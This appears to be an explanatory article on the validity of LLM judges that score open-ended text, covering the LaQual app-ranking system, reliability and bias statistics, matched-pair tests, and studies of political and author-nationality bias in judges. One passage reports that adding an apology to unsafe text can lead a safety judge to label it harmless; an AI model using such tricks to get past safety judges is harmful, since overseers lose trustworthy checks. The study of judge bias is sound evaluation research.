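# Validity threats when a language model scores open-ended output: bias, fixed thresholds and limits of scope

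## How a language model scores open-ended text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely next piece given everything before it. People use LLMs to write essays, plan trips and give advice. Most of this output is open-ended, meaning it has no single correct answer for a program to check it against. Since 2023, many researchers and companies have used a second language model to assess its quality. They give that model the task, the answer and some written criteria (a rubric), and ask it for a score. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the scoring model is the LLM judge.

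People use these scores to rank models, select training data and decide whether a product is good enough to release. If the judge has picked up a political, cultural or social slant from its own training data, the slant may affect the scores, and readers can't detect it from a score alone. Where a slant can enter and what the usual precautions can do about it depend on how the judge produces a score.

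### From word overlap to model judges

The older automatic measures, BLEU (2002, for machine translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries), count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference, an answer that a person wrote beforehand. This works tolerably when good answers resemble each other. But two good plans for a weekend in the same city may have almost no phrases in common, and a bad plan may overlap heavily with the reference. Someone also has to write new references for every new task.

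*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely automatic metrics reproduce human rankings of news summaries. It used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and 0 means no relation, three versions of ROUGE averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, while a judge that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.51. The best of the smaller models that other researchers had trained specially for evaluation reached 0.47, so part of the judge's appeal was that it needed only a prompt and no training.

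Human raters need no references either, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace them. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people (mostly graduate students) cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 also voted. On the initial questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude votes that named no winner. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between humans. GPT-4 still agrees with a person as often as a second person does, but that is a modest standard because two people often disagree.

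A judge model's agreement with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. SummEval contains ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with each panel and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the review period. About 95% of the papers report some automatic metric, and the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE still usually appear alongside newer methods. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*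 (2026) reports a similar finding from a hand-annotated set of papers on long-form text. Half of those papers use LLM judges, and a fifth of that half use the judge to score qualities that no human rated.

### LaQual, a judge for an app store

For example, *LaQual* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tries to rank "LLM apps" by quality. These are small applications that wrap a language model in instructions, and often in plugins or a document collection, for one job such as legal advice. Online stores offer very large numbers of them and rank them mainly by popularity, which developers can manipulate with fake reviews and keyword stuffing. Wang, Hou and colleagues tested LaQual on AppBuilder, a store run by the Chinese company Baidu, using Qwen-32B in every role that calls for a language model.

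In LaQual, the model first reads an app's description and writes a short label, for example "travel itinerary planning". A separate program measures how close the label is in meaning to the description, and if the similarity is below 0.7, the model writes a new one. LaQual then matches the label to a fixed tree of 3 categories, 10 subcategories and 62 tags.

The next step is screening, which needs no language model. LaQual uses the store's records of each app's views, interactions, favourites and copies, and its number of plugins, knowledge bases and built-in models. Since old apps have had longer to collect views, it takes the average per quarter and multiplies it by 0.99 for every quarter after the first. It then removes apps that miss the minimum values for their category. In the test, screening reduced the results of a search for "lawyer" from 18 apps to six, and those of a search for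 travel planners from 32 to six.

The scoring stage then begins with the model writing its own rubric. For each label, the model creates three metrics and describes what each of five score levels looks like. For travel planning, the metrics were how well the answer matched the user's personal requirements, how logical the itinerary was, and "content innovation", meaning unusual local suggestions. The model also writes test questions, such as a request for a three-day trip to Chengdu for a family with children on less than 3,000 yuan. LaQual filters out questions that are badly formed or too simple, sends the rest to the apps and collects the answers.

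The same model sets the criteria for a good answer before it scores any. A cultural preference about family holidays, for example, could enter through the metrics rather than the scores. The legal metrics have a different weakness. LaQual's instructions forbid metrics that need outside data, but one of the three legal metrics the model produced is the accuracy of legal citations. The judge receives the question, the answer and the criteria but no legal texts, so it can only compare the citations with what it learned in training.

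### One score from start to finish

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the general form of a judgment as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text under evaluation, C is the context (instructions and rubric), ⊕ joins them into one prompt, P is the model's probability function and E is the resulting evaluation. The formula is loose, but it shows that a judge is an ordinary language model continuing a prompt with text that contains a verdict.

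The LaQual prompt first describes the model as a "professional and objective" evaluation expert. It then gives the question about Chengdu, the app's itinerary and the criteria for one metric, and the model has to return a whole number from 1 to 5 with reasons. The MT-Bench prompt is less specific. It lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity and requires a rating from 1 to 10, but doesn't describe what separates a 6 from a 7. In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues have the model turn the criteria into a list of evaluation steps, then add those steps to the prompt.

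The model now assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which may be a word, part of a word or a digit. Where the score belongs, nearly all the probability falls on digits. Narayanan found that the tokens 1 to 5 together never received less than 0.9997. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives the log probabilities for a research-quality score, which convert to probabilities of about 0.9968 for a 3, 0.0032 for a 2 and 0.00005 for a 4.

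Something has to turn these probabilities into one score. The usual way is to let the model pick a token, and a setting named temperature controls how random the pick is. At a high temperature less likely tokens get a real chance. At zero the model always takes the likeliest one. LaQual sets the temperature to zero, to remove randomness and make its results reproducible. The alternative is to keep all the probabilities and average over them:

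score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

For the ChatGPT example the average is 2.997, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters when the probability is split between scores. Suppose two itineraries each have a 0.6 probability of scoring 4, and the remaining 0.4 falls on 5 for one and on 3 for the other. At temperature zero both get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

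Liu and colleagues proposed averaging because judges tend to give the same digit repeatedly and whole-number scores produce many ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, later tested it on pairs of answers where people had already chosen the better one. The average beat the likeliest score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored single answers by its likeliest token, 17% of the pairs on one benchmark were ties. The average was still 72% accurate on those pairs because it used information in the probabilities that the likeliest token discards. The gain shrinks if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by the end of the reasoning the probability is mostly on one score. With GPT-4o, reasoning first reduced the typical spread of the scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

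A program then has to find the score in the judge's reply. This is harder when the format is free, because a simple matching rule treats "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" as different even though they mean the same thing. LaQual asks for JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read, with the fields ordered as score, advantages, deficiencies and suggestions for improvement. A language model writes its output in order, so unless it reasons before filling in the fields, it chooses the score first and the reasons can only justify it. The MT-Bench prompt instead asks for the explanation before the rating.

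Some systems enforce the format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. Gu and colleagues warn that this can distort the model's probabilities and lower the quality of the output. Other systems correct the reply afterwards. The service described in OpenAI's *Graders* guide, which the company is now retiring, limits scores to the permitted range and turns any non-numeric reply into a 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a formatting error then gets the same score as the worst possible answer.

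One score is rarely the end product. Zheng and colleagues average 160 of them, two for each MT-Bench question. LaQual combines the judge's content score with a speed score, also from 1 to 5, which it reads off a table of tokens per second:

final score = 0.8 × content + 0.2 × speed

An app that scores 4 for content and 1 for speed gets 3.4 overall, and so does an app that scores 3 for content and 5 for speed. One point in the judge's content score therefore changes the overall score as much as the whole range of the speed scale, and a one-point bias in the judge would have the same effect.

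Many systems finish with a threshold, a fixed cut-off that turns the score into a decision. Microsoft's *general purpose evaluators* rate coherence and fluency from 1 to 5 and pass any score of 3 or higher unless the user changes the threshold. In the sample output, a response with a score of 4 gets the label "pass" and a one-sentence reason. LaQual applies its own cut-offs at the screening stage, but it suggests that a store could also refuse to list apps whose quality scores fall below a minimum, in which case the judge's scores would determine which apps users can find.

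### Scoring one output or comparing two

LaQual's judge scores one answer at a time, which researchers call single or pointwise scoring. In a pairwise comparison, a judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

A comparison can pick up differences too small to change a whole-number score, and it does not depend on a shared idea of what a 4 means. If a judge model scores every output too high, its rankings stay the same but its single scores rise above the pass mark. Zheng and colleagues also expected single scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model is changed. This matters for LaQual, which presents its underlying model as replaceable.

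Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so 6 apps make 15 pairs and 32 apps make 496. The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped their positions. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. Their remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times, which doubles the number of calls. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is any good, so a store that wants a minimum standard needs single scores or a fixed answer to compare against.

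Which format is more accurate seems to depend on the judge. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time on one benchmark when it compared answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a much smaller model trained for judging, did better on MT-Bench with separate scoring (81.6%) than with direct comparison (75.4%).

### The threats that LaQual's authors declare

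Wang and colleagues discuss threats to validity, which are reasons why their results might not support the conclusions readers draw. They concede that their screening thresholds are subjective, because they lacked complete data from the store and set the minimum values from practical experience. They also say that fixed values may exclude apps for niche uses. In response, they kept the minimums low and varied the functional requirements by category.

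The LaQual paper also acknowledges limits of scope. Its evidence comes from two kinds of app in one store, found with short search terms, and the prompts and the apps' content were in Chinese. LaQual scores only text. The thresholds might need new values on another platform, and the prompts and category names would need adapting for another language.

Bias is the threat that comes from the judge model itself. The authors write that the model may carry political, cultural or social biases from its training data or architecture, and that these can influence the scores, especially in subjective or open-ended cases. In response, they word the prompts carefully to constrain the model's behaviour, use standardised metrics fitted to each scenario to reduce ambiguity, and set the temperature to zero to make the results more consistent. They acknowledge that "it is not possible to fully eliminate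 model-internal bias" and ask readers to interpret the scores with this in mind.

The paper asserts this without testing it. It reports no experiment that changes the political side, cultural setting or identity of a writer while keeping the rest of the text the same, and no run without the remedies to show their effect. As evidence that bias exists, it cites two older studies, one on ChatGPT's fit with different cultures and one on implicit bias in language models, but neither examined LaQual's judge. The paper does compare the judge's scores with those of 28 human raters and finds moderate agreement, but a judge can agree with raters to that degree and still mark down one kind of answer, especially if the raters do the same. Elsewhere, the paper calls LaQual's ratings "objective and stable", in contrast to human ratings that scatter widely. Temperature zero gives some reason to expect stability,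 but the paper offers no test of objectivity.

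## Reliability, validity and bias in a judge's score

A score can be stable without being objective. Test designers distinguish reliability, validity and bias. Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same output gives the same result. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, for example that a travel plan with a 4 is more useful than one with a 3. Bias is a systematic difference in score caused by something other than the construct, the quality the score should measure.

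A judge can be reliable without being valid. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average, and they were 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because any two people's scores correlated at about 0.94 or higher.

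A judge can also be reliable and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly on repeated runs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A judge without position bias should pick the first answer about half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B were off by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, yet both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs.

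A judge can also be unbiased but unreliable. Suppose a plan deserves a 3 and a judge gives it 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5 in five runs, with the same scatter for every kind of text. The average is right and no group is disadvantaged, but any single score is nearly useless. A judge that gives every text a 3 is also unbiased towards any group, but its scores don't distinguish good texts from bad ones.

Researchers don't use these words consistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy and robustness to bias as parts of "reliability", while Tiwari's title uses the word to mean agreement with people. When researchers call a judge reliable, readers need to check what they measured.

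### An error model for one score

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

score = quality + severity + bias towards a feature + random error

Quality is the score the text deserves. Severity is the judge's tendency to score higher or lower than a reference, and in this model it is the same for every text. Bias applies only to texts with a particular feature, such as a political position or an author's name that sounds foreign. Random error changes from run to run.

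Suppose two travel plans both deserve a 3.5, but the judge scores everything 0.3 too low and takes another 0.4 off the second plan because its author's name sounds foreign. The judge's random error has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 0.6 points, the figure that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports for two small OpenAI judges. Over many runs, the plans average 3.2 and 2.8. In a single run, random error can easily hide this gap, because it alone typically separates the two scores by about 0.85. If the judge scores each plan 100 times, the random error in each average falls to 0.06. Repetition doesn't reduce the severity of 0.3 or the bias of 0.4, so the gap looks more precise but is still unfair.

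Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make the same point about height. The average of many ruler measurements approaches a person's true height only if the ruler is unbiased. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more than women do, so the error depends on gender, and collecting more of the same data won't remove it.

When one judge compares two texts, its severity lowers both scores equally and so cancels out, but its bias for or against a feature remains if only one text has that feature. This assumes that a judge is equally severe with every text, which is a simplification, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a judge's severity varies with the quality of the essay.

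Psychometrics, the study of tests and ratings, has more exact versions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model, which predicts the odds that a rater gives a score one step higher:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on this criterion, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. The equation has no term for other features of the text, so if all the judges mark down the same kind of text, the model can only estimate a lower θ for those texts.

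Generalizability theory, another branch of psychometrics, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to benchmarks that rank AI systems:

error variance = V(system, item) / items + V(system, judge) / judges + V(system, item, judge) / (items × judges) + V(random) / (items × judges × runs)

V(system, judge), for example, measures how far judges differ in which systems they favour. The number of runs appears only in the last term. With invented values of 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.36 for the four variances, 100 test items, one judge and one run, the error variance is 0.0496. Using ten runs instead reduces this by about 7%, while using four judges with one run each reduces it by about 67%. Prompt wording can also matter, so *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives prompt severity its own term.

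Adding judges reduces only the effect of preferences that differ between them. If all the judges favour the same system for the same bad reason, averaging their scores can't reveal the bias, and the calculation counts it as a real difference between systems.

### Reliability statistics that describe the test material

Some reliability statistics are attractive because they need neither human labels nor repeated runs. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that they may reveal very little about the judge.

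Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements to look for in the answer. The construction determined the correct verdicts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of the individual checks wrong. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient that rises when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. KR-20 therefore does not measure the judge's reliability here, because a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

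This happens because, with only one judge and one prompt, the data provide no way to separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. In a simulation with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The near-identical values in the real test were partly luck. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were clustered, which raised it again.

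Two other statistics fail for related reasons. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from a pass mark with the error in those scores, and people can mistake it for the chance of a correct pass or fail. For error-free verdicts it was between 0.54 and 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a result would survive a different sample of checklist items, and for error-free verdicts it was 0.75 to 0.85. Both are useful for questions about the checklist, but for claims about the judge, Zhu recommends correct labels or a test that varies the judge or its prompt. Comparing the verdicts with correct labels showed that Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

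Zhu tested one judge on one set of artificial answers, so the numbers won't apply to other tests. The argument about what the statistics can distinguish doesn't depend on those numbers.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Test theorists, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, treat validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. For example, a 4 for LaQual's legal citation accuracy may be decent evidence that the answer cites laws in a relevant and orderly way. It is weak evidence that the citations are correct, because the judge had no legal texts to check them against.

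Jacobs and Wallach use the term construct validity for the overall question of whether a measure captures the construct in a meaningful and useful way. They divide it into seven kinds and treat each as a matter of degree. The right-hand column shows how each applies to a judge of travel plans.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | An empty answer gets a 5. |
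| Content | Does the measure cover the construct, and only the construct? | The rubric ignores whether the museums are open. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other, validated measures of the same thing? | Experienced travel agents rank the plans quite differently. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores track something else more than they should? | Longer plans score higher whatever they contain. |
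| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that the measure didn't use? | Travellers abandon high-scoring plans as often as low-scoring ones. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support sensible hypotheses about the construct? | Access to live maps makes no difference to scores for route planning. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers drop local customs that the judge doesn't reward. |

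Most of the LaQual paper's evidence about its scores is convergent. The rank correlation between the judge and the average human rater was 0.621 for legal apps and 0.595 for travel apps, each calculated from 18 scores. In a separate test, 12 users rated how objective and reliable the results seemed, giving LaQual an average of 4.85 out of 7 and the ordinary store 3.90. These ratings show only face validity, because users can't tell from a report whether the judge marked down another kind of answer.

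### Why a biased judge is a construct-validity problem

The LaQual paper lists its validity threats by type, with subjective screening thresholds under content validity; political, cultural and social bias under internal validity; and the limited range of apps and settings under external validity.

External validity is the usual name for how far a result holds elsewhere, but the other two labels are less standard. Content validity would concern whether views, favourites and plugins cover what makes an app good, which is a larger question than where to put the cut-offs. Internal validity normally concerns whether a study shows that one thing caused another, or whether something else could explain the result. A judge that marks down a political position has a more basic fault, because its score measures quality mixed with agreement. This is a problem of construct validity, and of discriminant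 validity in particular.

Jacobs and Wallach describe US hospitals that used models to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. The models used expected cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black. Better cost predictions would not have fixed this, because the models were predicting cost instead of need.

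A construct validity problem can become an internal validity problem when the measurement error differs between the groups in an experiment. Rodrigues (2026) documents a case from his own work in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one had false instructions about the destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the error rate as scored by the judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues concluded that the false information was spreading. But the judge flagged any mention of a wrong fact, including sentences in which an agent reported a teammate's mistake, and agents made more of these reports when they could read each other's messages.

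Rodrigues had three other judges separate wrong facts that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The increase in asserted errors disappeared (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004). Of 50 outputs from agents that had read the false destination, 49 attributed it to another source. The original conclusion therefore doesn't hold, although the new labels come from language models, no person has checked them, and some later runs did find a small increase.

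LaQual's labelling isn't unusual in software engineering. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) also lists bias from pretraining under internal validity, although it lists the use of an LLM judge under construct validity. The label matters because it suggests a remedy. For internal validity, keeping prompts and settings fixed is a sensible way to protect an experiment from outside influences, but finding out what a score measures, which is a question of construct validity, requires changing the text and seeing how the score changes.

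### When a gap in scores counts as bias

Suppose a judge gives 50 progressive essays an average of 3.6 and 50 conservative essays an average of 3.2. In the error model, severity cancels and random error mostly averages out, which leaves

gap = difference in quality + difference in bias

The 0.4 gap in average scores could be entirely bias, or the conservative essays in this collection could be worse. The bias could also be smaller or larger than the gap. Even equal averages wouldn't prove that the judge is fair, because bias could offset a real difference in quality.

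A matched pair is designed to remove differences in quality. The tester takes one text and changes a single feature, such as the author's name or the side it argues for, and the judge scores both versions. If the versions are equal in quality, a consistent gap in their scores over many pairs is bias. What counts as equal depends on the construct. A family-friendly itinerary is better for someone who asked for one, but not in general. If the rubric includes accuracy, reversing a true claim makes the text worse, so a lower score is correct.

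The main objection is that truly matched texts may not exist outside the simplest cases. Changing a name leaves the argument intact, but essays for and against higher taxes need different evidence, and the best available evidence may not be equally strong on both sides. Cultures also differ in what makes an argument polite, direct or complete. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a related problem with the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. They regard similarity as a contested construct, which people can disagree about because their values differ.

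In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to lengthen single scientific sentences without changing their claims. Their first attempts added phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new, and most readers noticed. After the researchers removed such phrases, readers still disagreed about additions that looked harmless. One of the three annotators thought that describing aerosols as "the artificially designed particles" changed the claim, while the other two almost never objected to such descriptions. The researchers dropped this kind of edit.

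Matched pairs are still useful, but testers need to check that the texts match. People from both sides can rate the two texts without knowing the purpose, and testers can keep only the pairs that these raters judge equal. The remaining texts may be blander than real political writing, where a bias might be stronger. If identical texts under different names get consistently different scores, that is strong evidence of bias, as long as the name is irrelevant to the task. With rewritten arguments, the strength of the evidence depends on how far raters agree that the two versions match.

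### Invariance and construct sensitivity

A judge that gives every output a 3 passes every matched-pair test, so passing these tests doesn't show that a judge is good. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two properties. Invariance (S) is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and construct sensitivity (R) is the share of relevant edits that change it. A perfect judge scores 1 on both.

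Neither S nor R limits the other. Irrelevant and relevant edits are separate sets of cases, so someone could build a judge that keeps its verdict on any chosen share of irrelevant edits and changes it on any chosen share of relevant ones. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. S and R average 0.5 for each judge, although the judges fail in opposite ways, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers together.

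The researchers used scientific sentences and asked whether each claimed more than its evidence supported. Relevant edits widened a claim's scope, such as from "some" cases to "all", or strengthened the claim, such as by removing "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, formality or order of clauses. Three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits that had the intended effect.

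Seven judges then graded the sentences. To compare R fairly, the researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept its S at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the relevant edits, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so after 9.3%. All seven noticed wider scope more often than stronger wording, and they caught only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

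Chen and colleagues suspect that earlier tests missed this because of the labels used to check judges. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a public dataset marks as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short letter sequences. On the four datasets that contain pairs, these programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of a judge's agreement with people could therefore come from surface features rather than an assessment of the content. The researchers can't rule out that the MT-Bench result simply reflects people's real preference for longer or better formatted answers.

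The low sensitivity was measured on only one construct, overclaiming in scientific statements, so it doesn't show how well judges notice a worse travel plan or a politically one-sided essay. The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models, and the strongest current ones may do better. A judge may also register a change that is too small to move its verdict across the cut-off. The proof has none of these limits. It shows that a judge's indifference to irrelevant features is never, by itself, evidence that it responds to relevant ones.

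### The argument of "Neither Valid nor Reliable?"

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly checking them. They dispute four assumptions behind the practice.

The first threat to validity is the assumption that a judge can stand in for human judgement. The usual evidence for this is a correlation with human ratings, which only helps if those ratings are valid. The judge and the human raters are also often given different tasks. SummEval's annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies gave judges a scale from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and one study didn't define fluency.

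Agreement with human raters or among judges can justify replacing a human rater with a model, but it can't show that the raters or the judges are unbiased. Defenders of model judges argue that a judge only has to do as well as another human rater, a standard GPT-4 met on MT-Bench. They also cite agreement between judges. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 among four judges and 0.82 with human ratings. However, the people in that check rated how appropriate one judge's verdicts were instead of scoring the answers independently. The four judges also came from only two companies and may share biases.

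The next assumption is that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, which threatens discriminant validity. Judges also give plausible explanations for their scores, but nobody has checked whether these reflect how the scores were produced, so they add only face validity. Small changes to a text can also change the verdict. For example, adding an apology to an unsafe text may be enough for a safety judge to label it harmless.

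The best reply is that judges have improved. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges (correlations below 0.011). They also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the same judge reached 0.489 and no judge exceeded 0.511. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that judges come close to human scores when tasks are structured and criteria are explicit. So the reply is stronger for tasks with right or wrong answers than for open-ended text.

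Scalability is the third assumption. Developers now use related models to write training data, give feedback during training and score the result. Judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, and public test questions may be in their training data. High scores may then reflect similarity to the judge, which weakens predictive and discriminant validity. A defender can answer that this is a fault in how people use judges, since Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write, check and judge their edits. But such separation doesn't help with biases that different families have learned from similar data.

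Finally, Chehbouni and colleagues question whether judges are cheap. They accept that a judge usually costs less than human raters, but they also count crowdworkers' lost income, the energy and water that models use, and the harm from social bias. All of these come under consequential validity. The first two may matter but arguably don't affect whether a score is accurate, whereas social bias makes the score wrong for some texts.

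The case against reliability is weaker than the case against validity. The paper defines systematic error as a problem of validity and random error as a problem of reliability, but then treats preferences for position and length as threats to reliability, even though a judge can repeat such preferences perfectly. The case against validity shows a lack of evidence that judges' scores are valid more than it shows that judges fail. Chehbouni and colleagues call the enthusiasm for judges premature but still see good uses for them, such as sparing people from rating traumatic material. In 2025 they could cite only a few studies of social bias, including one on gender and one in which identity markers changed the verdict, and they concluded that judges probably reproduce the biases already known from other uses of language models.

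## Does the judge's political leaning change its scores?

Political bias comes first on the LaQual paper's list. Many studies examine the politics of language models, but only a few test for judge bias, which means that politics changes the scores a model gives to a text. Some of the other studies ask a model for its opinions, often with a questionnaire designed for voters. Others ask it to write something and look for a slant in the text.

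The political opinions a model states are weak evidence of how it scores, because a model could state strong views and still score fairly, or state none and still give one side lower scores. Slant in a model's own writing is also weak evidence. *IssueBench* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned towards the positions of Democratic voters on 20 US issues, but it didn't test how those models score text.

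Studies of political slant often rely on model judges. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three such judges classed 80.8% of GPT's replies in political conversations as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative. If the judges place the centre too far left or right, these shares are wrong too. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.626 between the average left–right scores that three model judges and three people gave 100 replies, which leaves considerable room for error.

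### Party names in annotation

The simplest direct test changes only the party name in a statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an experiment that two political scientists had run on human coders in 2018. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Two OpenAI models and two Meta models labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, once without a party name and once with each of four names, so that "we" became "we Greens" or "we Social Democrats".

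The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement "positive" with the Greens' name than with no party name, and 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative" with the name of the far-right Freedom Party. Human coders had reacted only to these two parties, but the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right ones. The estimated size of the effect depends on the statistical method. With the 2018 study's method, which accounts for differences between statements, the Greens' name adds 45.6 points for the models and 22 for people. Random error can't explain the effect, because the models ran at temperature zero and Meta's two models gave almost the same labels in all ten runs.

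The labels describe a statement's stance, not its quality, and a party's name can help clarify what a vague statement means. An "objective" immigration policy probably means something different to the Greens than to the Freedom Party. The name's effect on the label is bias if the task is to classify only the wording, but the name is relevant if the task is to work out what the party intends. People read political text in a similar way. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that favourable coverage of Democratic figures moved the labels of both human experts and models to the left, while favourable coverage of Donald Trump moved them to the right.

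### Naming an author or a supporter

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) reports a much larger test. According to the May 2025 preprint, four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from vaccine mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements ten times on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no author, and the others attributed the text to a language model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

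When no author was given, average agreement was above 0.9 for every combination of writer and judge. When the author was given as "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's average fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, but this drop was not statistically significant.

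Germani and Spitale argue that the models expect people to share their government's position and judge statements against that position. The models' explanations fit this better than hostility towards China. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal didn't match the American system. The argument also fits the results for Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with "Chinese" authors and slightly less with "American" ones. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the score.

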